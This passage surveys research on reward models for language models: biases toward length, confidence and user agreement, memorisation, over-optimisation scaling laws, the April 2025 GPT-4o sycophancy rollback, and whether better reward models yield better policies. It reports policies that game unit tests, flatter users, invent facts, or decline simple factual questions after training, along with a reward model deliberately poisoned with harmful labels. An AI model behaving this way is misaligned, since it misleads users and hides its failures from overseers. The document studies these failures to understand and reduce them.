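Suppose labellers compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and always choose the more accurate answer, which is also the longer one in 80 pairs. The reward model can measure length exactly, but its fact check picks the more accurate answer only 70% of the time, whether or not that answer is longer. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each cue's weight equals the log-odds that the cue is right. The weight is therefore log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for length and log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for the fact check.

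| Longer answer is | Fact check is | Training pairs | Score lead of the accurate answer | Pairs if length means nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Right | 56 | +2.23 | 35 |
| Accurate | Wrong | 24 | +0.54 | 15 |
| Inaccurate | Right | 14 | −0.54 | 35 |
| Inaccurate | Wrong | 6 | −2.23 | 15 |

When length and the fact check disagree, the model ranks the answers by length, so the fact check never changes the order. The model still ranks 80 of the 100 pairs correctly. But if it scores a policy whose long answers are no better than its short ones, its accuracy falls to 50%, although the fact check alone would still be right 70% of the time.

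Every label in this example is correct, but the model extends a pattern to answers where it doesn't hold. Adding pairs in which the longer answer is wrong would help, and developers also try reweighting the data or changing the loss. In another dataset, labellers might choose long answers simply because they like them. A model that learns this preference is predicting its labellers well, so the fault is in the labels. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the pattern, so the developer has to change who labels, what they look for or how much time they have to check.

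### Length, confidence and agreement in current models

RM-Bench showed that elaborate formatting can mislead a leading reward model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for sensitivity to other cues. One was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four were recent and included Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

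One test for length bias used school maths problems. It compared a wrong answer with a right one of similar length, then with a padded version of the right one that averaged 477 words. Padding doesn't affect correctness, so it shouldn't affect how often a model prefers the right answer. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the ordinary right answers but usually picked the padded ones. Several recent models became more likely to prefer the wrong answer once the right one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

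Confident wording affected the scores of all five models. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without hedging higher, so training on their scores would tend to make a policy sound certain even when it is wrong.

To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each model got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it on 24% to 63% of these questions. Lack of knowledge can't explain these errors, because the same models had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion.

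Some of these cues are easier to remove than others. The team averaged a model's hidden states for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and removed the component along that direction from the hidden state before the last layer computed the reward. This reduced the bias against hedging, and the same method applied to length reduced length bias, both with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method did not work for agreement, because any change that reduced agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

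### When the labels carry the bias

Some of these cues come from what people prefer. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, compared two reward models at OpenAI, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one on those of experts who knew the company's policies better. For each reward model, they trained a language model to write rubrics and rewarded it when an LLM judge following the rubric made the same choices as the reward model.

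The rubric for the general users' model favoured a confident tone, accepting the user's premise, and concrete output even if it had minor inaccuracies. The rubric for the experts' model penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the difference. If the rest reflects the raters' preferences, a more accurate reward model for the general users would reward flattery more consistently.

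Labels can also accurately record people's judgements of the wrong quality. Sodhi and colleagues examined a reward model trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked. It gave a higher score to a page with a better layout but broken buttons, which is reasonable if only appearance matters.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of preference labels with a gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. A reward built from separately scored criteria reproduced much less of it, because it could learn only patterns that its criteria could express.

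### Searching for biases nobody has named

Tests like these require someone to think of the cue first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated that step. A language model was given sampled answers with their rewards and asked which attributes went with high scores. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward but made the answer worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which acted as judge. The search kept the most promising attributes, generated variations on them and tested those too. This definition mainly catches errors in fitting the reward model, since the judge is likely to share some of people's preferences.

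The team searched 20 topics for biases in the same Skywork model. They found 17 candidates in seven of the topics and confirmed ten of them on new prompts. In the strangest case, the model gave higher rewards to answers to political questions when the words were separated by three spaces. The team found this bias by luck, because one sampled answer contained a typo. That led the language model to suggest typos and then doubled words, both of which lowered the reward. It then suggested extra spacing, which raised the reward.

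A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. Adding plausible false details to the answer raised its reward by 2.5 points on average. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap implies people would prefer the fabricated answer 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it 16% of the time.

Some preferences appeared only for certain kinds of prompt. The model favoured bold text across a broad mixture of prompts, but favoured lists only when users asked for how-to guides. A test on general prompts would have missed the preference for lists. The method can also miss biases because its first suggestions can only describe attributes that some sampled answers already have. A policy might never produce triple spaces during training, in which case that bias would do no harm.

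*RewardExplainer* (2026) ran a smaller search on another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit its training data by memorising individual pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training a small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, 25 times on different subsets of the same data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. A pair has a memorisation score of 0.5 if, for example, the models give the chosen answer a 90% probability when they have trained on the pair and 40% when they haven't. They applied this to two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community.

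Memorisation was highest for pairs in which one answer was clearly better, although it would be most useful for close or unusual comparisons that no general rule covers. In PRISM, the training loss took the strength of each preference into account, which may have encouraged this pattern, but the Community models showed it without that information.

The reward models also memorised incidental patterns from how the data was collected. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of how well the reward model did on a pair of answers was which language models wrote them. In Community, the reward models memorised the choices of less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, so the recruitment wave may have mattered more than their education.

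On pairs they hadn't seen, the models relied on simple rules, favouring longer answers and those that did what the user asked. They tended to memorise the exceptions, such as a short answer or a refusal that people had preferred. Adding a few pairs in which the longer answer is wrong may therefore not fix the invented example above, because the model may memorise those pairs and still follow the rule elsewhere. The evidence is correlational, and the individual scores are noisy because there were only five models per held-out pair.

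### Single words and inherited values

Some of what a reward model learns comes from sources other than preference data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

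Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based one to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

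The likely reason is that such words appear disproportionately in rejected answers. If so, the model failed to capture the labellers' preferences, because they rejected what the answers said about a group and the model learned to give lower scores to any mention of it. The team also compared the scores with rankings from a website where volunteers compare Wikipedia topics. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 topics, while its average rank across the reward models was about 6,600th. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but the difference is very large.

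Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the contrast between love and freedom. They used 54 versions of the question and a psychologists' word list that separates agency (words such as "success" and "ability") from communion ("family", "friendship"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma. The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way before any preference training, in the probabilities they gave these words.

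The team then trained its own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 or more pairs from another dataset, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Presumably few of the pairs had any bearing on whether love matters more than freedom, so the labels did little to change how the models scored such answers. One-word answers are a narrow test, but they show that the choice of base model determines some of the reward model's values.

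### Narrow harmful preferences can spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* tested whether this also happens in reward models by further training two Skywork models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labelled as preferred.

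Before this training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in none of 799 test pairs. After training on medical advice, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs on seven other topics, including careers, law and home safety. After training on financial advice, it did so in 97%. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where it preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

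The team also trained a control model on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as chosen. This model preferred harmful answers in about 10% of the advice pairs and almost never on the open-ended questions, so the harmful labels caused most of the change. But the politeness training still shrank the average gap between sound and harmful answers from 37 points to 3. Narrow fine-tuning of any kind may make a reward model's distinctions less clear.

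The labels in this experiment were deliberately wrong, but training on them spread the error beyond medicine or finance. A developer would see little sign of this in standard tests. On RewardBench 2, the overall score fell only from 83.8% to about 79%, still above that of the unmodified Qwen-based Skywork model. The safety score fell by 7 to 11 points, which a developer could easily mistake for an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning. This is a practical risk for anyone who downloads a reward model from a public site.

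The original language models were more resistant. DPO on the same pairs raised one Llama model's preference for harmful answers from 25% to between 67% and 71%, but none of the 800 answers sampled from the DPO-trained models was misaligned. The comparison is loose because the team measured the language models' preferences by the probability they assigned to each answer.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

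Preferences can also conflict even when all the labels are reasonable. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on the helpful part, the harmless part or both.

Reward models trained only on harmlessness data learned to prefer refusals almost everywhere. They ranked the refusal first for 99% of unsafe requests, and ranked the answer first for only 6% of requests that sounded unsafe but deserved an answer. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data often did worse than the better of the two kinds trained on only one. On one set of pairs designed to make the wrong answer attractive, the harmlessness models scored 74%, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models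 21%.

Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the 74% as robustness to deceptive answers, but the harmlessness models may simply give lower scores to answers that look helpful. That would also explain why they scored only 16% to 38% on three sets of ordinary chat comparisons.

They also found that, of the items at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got an average of 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Some of the loss may be due to guesswork rather than conflict. On the Focus questions from RewardBench 2, the mixed models got 25% of these items right, the rate expected from choosing randomly among four answers.

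Evidence from inside the models more strongly suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other. Copying these neurons' activity into a mixed model from a helpfulness model and from a harmlessness model pushed its behaviour in opposite directions. Larger reward models may be better able to represent the two goals separately. But a reward model still has to combine them in a single score, and the two sets of labels don't determine how much risk a given amount of help is worth.

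### Where no single score is right

Labellers also disagree for good reasons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) notes that some people want detailed explanations, and that some want a strict refusal where others prefer a helpful redirection. Verhoeven and colleagues found that pairs about politically charged topics, where the better answer depends on the user's position, were hard to predict even for models trained on them.

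Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to a political question and 40% prefer answer B. A Bradley-Terry model can represent this split exactly, with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Optimising a policy against this score can distort the split. If the policy begins with A and B equally likely, the KL-penalised objective with β = 1 leads it to give A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer B almost never see it.

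The reward model would learn the same score gap if everyone preferred A but pressed the wrong button 40% of the time, and then it would be right to give A nearly always. With one label per pair, a developer can't tell whether people disagree or make mistakes. Asking the same people again would help, because careless mistakes vary between attempts while considered preferences mostly stay the same. If the disagreement is real, more labels will measure it more precisely but won't resolve it, so the developer has to let the score depend on the user or decide whose preference counts.

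## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a reward model

A bias in a reward model does little damage while few answers benefit from it, but optimisation makes such answers common, as the best-of-n examples showed. Selecting for higher scores also selects for larger overestimates. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores four points above average is then typically two points better than average and overrated by two.

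In this simple case quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse in the region that training moves into. Suppose quality rises by one point per 100 words up to 400 words and then falls at the same rate. Answers of up to 300 words show only the rise, so a reward model trained on them may extrapolate it. It would then give seven points to a 700-word answer that is worth one point, the same as a 100-word answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expect errors of this second kind to cause most of the decline they measured.

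### The gold-model experiment

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty. The proxy score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell.

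One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten sampled answers, a small proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which received 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. Among 100, its top-scoring answer was a rambling sentence about a tornado, which received 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which received 0.55 from the gold model, more than the sponge. The gold model evidently has flaws too, and the experiment measures only how far a proxy's scores differ from those of the gold model that labelled its training data, not from human judgements.

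Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast optimisation helps at first and β how fast over-optimisation eats into the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This gives

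d = α / 2β, with a gain of α² / 4β

The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented coefficients, with α = 1 in both columns. The values of d are calculated from n using the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n.

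| Samples n | d | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Cutting β by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter and moves it from about 148 samples to about 1,400. At 16 samples, the reward models with the original and lower β are hard to tell apart.

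Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fitted well when tested up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and after more optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped, provided it was new. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 did substantially better.

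Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than a smaller policy and gained less, but that both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may break down for policies able to manipulate a reward model deliberately. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, however, NVIDIA's team later found that more capable policies exploited the chat reward model more.

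### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is more certain than the exact formula. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubric rewards. In one run, where the policy was trained on medical questions and tested on a different, harder set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

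The true reward does not always decline, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm in best-of-n. The true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which answers the reward model overrates.

Gold reward can also level off rather than fall sharply. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies and reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward had stopped improving but had hardly fallen. The team attributes this to a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of their main runs.

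A flat average can hide serious damage on particular kinds of prompt. One of the reward models in that experiment, built on Llama, gave higher scores to displays of diligence than to plain answers. A Llama policy trained against it left 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 21% before training, and typically explained how to look the answer up. Its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. A reward model built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The starting policies already did so in 83% and 95% of tests, which left little room for the rate to rise.

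Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they argue, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model treats alignment as picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in the model, give no information about any others. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so no policy can gain more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, however far it moves from its starting point. The KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since moving beyond it brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation.

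Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm, but √M explained only 80.3%. Peak gold reward therefore rises slowly with more data, since √log M is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. The theory does not account for real reward models generalising to answers outside their data. In the tests, the researchers also selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy.

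The KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the largest possible reward gain for each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

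### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

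Changing the weights given to different reward signals can reverse what a policy learns, even if no signal gets worse. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 points below a frank one on the primary signal and 0.8 points above it on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer scores 0.28 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.08 points higher, so training makes flattery more common.

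OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to training, so it was a weak check on the effects of training on them.

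This case is less clear than the laboratory experiments. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the new signal. The ratings may also have accurately measured what users liked in the moment, in which case predicting them better would not have helped.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual defence is to limit how far the policy moves, either with a KL penalty in the training objective or by stopping early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. It made the gold score settle sooner but did not raise it at any given KL divergence, though they suspected this result depended on their settings. Wang and colleagues found that with a very loose penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at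 coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05.

Early stopping requires knowing where the peak is, which the proxy score doesn't show. In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, the proxy scored the policy at step 600 higher than the one at step 240, although the later policy was worse. To find the peak, a developer needs occasional human ratings or a better scorer kept out of training. Even then, early stopping only avoids the decline and doesn't raise the peak.

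A KL penalty can also fail if a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly scores 1,000. Making such answers a thousand times as common adds about one point to the average score and requires only 0.006 nats of KL divergence. If one answer in a trillion mistakenly scores a million, the same gain requires only about 0.00001 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality.

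The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not appear to have this problem. They searched for text that would get very high scores from one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Putting an upper limit on the reward rules the problem out, because it limits how much any single error can raise the reward.

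### Ensembles and cautious scoring

Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores, since an answer that one model overrates may not be overrated by the others. Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 1, half of it common to all the models. Averaging five models cuts the variance to 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the policy likewise ends up optimised for whatever bias the reward models share.

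*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, and that they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes. Separate pretraining is far more expensive than separate fine-tuning, so most developers can't pretrain several models for an ensemble.

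More cautious methods use the lowest score in the ensemble or otherwise assume the worst plausible reward. This can lower the quality of answers, because reward models may also disagree about unusually good ones. Wang and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores from reward models built on different base models. LLM judges preferred its answers to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on one reward model. Answers from the policy trained on both also grew to 728 tokens, perhaps because both reward models scored longer answers higher. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard worst-case method reached a lower peak gold reward than plain PPO.

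### Refreshing the reward model

Penalties and ensembles add no information about which of the policy's new answers are good. Developers can get that information by collecting preferences on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

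β × d × log k

Going from one round to four therefore adds 1.39βd, while going from four to eight adds only 0.69βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better than training it only on the latest ones.

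Restarting each round from the original policy gave the most reliable results. A policy carried over from an over-optimised round often failed to recover, partly because its answers had lost variety, leaving fewer good alternatives for a better reward model to reinforce.

A less expensive option is to check only some answers during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random sample of answers, and subtracted a penalty when the proxy had overrated an answer by a wide margin. Checking 20% of answers with a small penalty raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%. Checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%, probably in part because a few heavily penalised answers dominated the updates. Checking only the answers on which two reward models disagreed most, about 8% of the total, gave a win rate of 73.1%. In real training, people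 or a much more expensive judge would have to do the checking.

### Why verifiable rewards can be exploited

Verifiable rewards once seemed to avoid the problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with its helpfulness reward model, along with worse performance on complex reasoning.

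*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classes verifiable rewards as imperfect proxies, alongside learned reward models, because maths checkers and unit tests are known to make errors. A program that passes its tests by recognising the test inputs earns the same reward as one that solves the problem.

Verifiable rewards do have an upper limit, so an exploit can score as high as a correct answer but never higher. Whether the exploit takes over then depends largely on how often the policy finds each. Suppose a policy solves an easy task legitimately in 50% of attempts and games the tests in 1%. About 2% of the rewarded attempts are exploits, so training mostly reinforces legitimate solutions. On a hard task that the policy solves legitimately in 0.1% of attempts and games in 1%, about 91% of the rewarded attempts are exploits. Training then mostly reinforces gaming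 the tests, which the policy may also start doing on tasks it could have solved. The pass rate rises in both cases, so a developer who watches only the pass rate will mistake the exploits on the hard task for progress.

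## Whether a better reward model produces a better language model

Since 2024, several teams have tested whether a better reward model produces a better language model by training the same policy with different reward models, and their results disagree. In some experiments, more accurate reward models gave clearly better policies. In others, accuracy stopped mattering beyond a modest level. Later theoretical work partly explains the disagreement by showing that the speed of training depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

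### Experiments in which better reward models helped

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) cleaned HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, to get labels they could trust before comparing reward models. They had GPT-4 judge each pair four times and dropped pairs on which its verdicts split evenly, pairs with an empty or duplicate answer, and pairs in which the chosen answer was toxic. This removed about 5% of the training pairs. GPT-4 reversed the original label in 29% of the remaining pairs, so accuracy on the cleaned data largely measures agreement with GPT-4.

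The team then trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with PPO against each of four reward models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same settings. Human raters compared the resulting policies' answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. A larger reward model, Starling-34B, also scored them.

| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned test pairs (%) | Starling-34B's score for the policy | Human verdicts: win / tie / loss (%) |
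|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3 | −8.5 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2 | −8.2 | 58 / 20 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0 | −7.7 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2 | −7.5 | 80 / 18 / 2 |

More accurate reward models produced better policies, but the size of the improvement doesn't follow accuracy closely. Replacing Ziya with Pythia raised accuracy by two points and the policy's win rate by 22 points, while the next six points of accuracy turned losses into ties without adding wins. On the helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with Pythia scored higher than the one trained with Starling-7B, although Starling-7B was eight points more accurate there. The four reward models came from different developers, so they differ in many ways besides accuracy.

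Beaver ranked the pairs worse than chance, yet people preferred its policy's answers to the dataset's twice as often as the reverse. This may be because Alpaca-7B already wrote better answers than the dataset's before PPO. The comparison doesn't include Alpaca-7B before PPO, so it doesn't show how much any of the four reward models improved it.

A higher average reward during training did not mean a better policy. The average was highest with Beaver, which produced the worst policy, and lowest with Starling-7B, which produced the best. Each reward model has its own zero point and scale, so their average rewards are not directly comparable.

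Liu, Yi and colleagues also ran DPO on the original and the cleaned data. Cleaning raised the score from Starling-34B on the mixed test set by 0.7 points for one model and 0.3 for another, which suggests that better preference data helps even without a separate reward model.

In a more controlled comparison for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat test graded by an LLM judge, especially after a correction for style. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on AIME 2025, a maths competition, while coding results differed by less than 1%. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. RewardBench scores did not always predict which reward model would work best,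 perhaps because most were already above 90.

### Experiments in which the gains levelled off

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores, which predict best-of-16 results well, also predict the results of reinforcement learning. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine benchmarks. Its average before PPO was 54.1. A version trained with DPO, on the same preference data the team used for its own reward models, had reached 60.3.

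The weakest reward models produced worse policies. Among reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, a higher score made little difference, and the policies all ended up close to the DPO result.

The team reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs across several training settings, which may have hidden some differences between the reward models. A reward model that a policy starts to exploit early can look as good as one that resists exploitation for much longer, if both lead to the same peak performance. The shared plateau may also come from limits in the policy or the preference data, since DPO reached it without a separate reward model.

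Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were poorly matched. One such mismatch was starting the reward model from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also lowered results, but by less. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench 2 did not improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

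An earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found a similar plateau. It varied one part of preference training at a time, starting from Tülu 2 13B, which averaged 56.8 on the study's benchmarks. The choice of preference data mattered most, with DPO averages ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points on average. The table shows the effect of improving the reward model by making it larger or by adding more varied training data.

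| Reward model and its data | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | PPO on GSM8K | PPO on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixed | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixed | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

All three improved reward models did better on RewardBench and in best-of-16 sampling, but only one raised the average score after PPO training, and by just 0.6 points. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on mixed data led to a gain of more than five points on AlpacaEval 2, which can't be seen in the average, so a developer who cared mainly about chat might have chosen that model.

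The ranking that puts data first and the reward model third is weaker evidence against the importance of reward models than it seems. In PPO, preference data affects the policy only through the reward model, so better data can also improve the reward model. Ivison and colleagues compared the datasets using DPO, where the policy's own implicit reward takes the place of a separate reward model.

Other experiments have also given mixed results. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that training with a 32-billion-parameter reward model gave better results on reasoning tasks than training with a 9-billion-parameter one, but worse results on AlignBench, a test of general alignment. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between generative reward models' accuracy on one benchmark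 and the results of RLHF.

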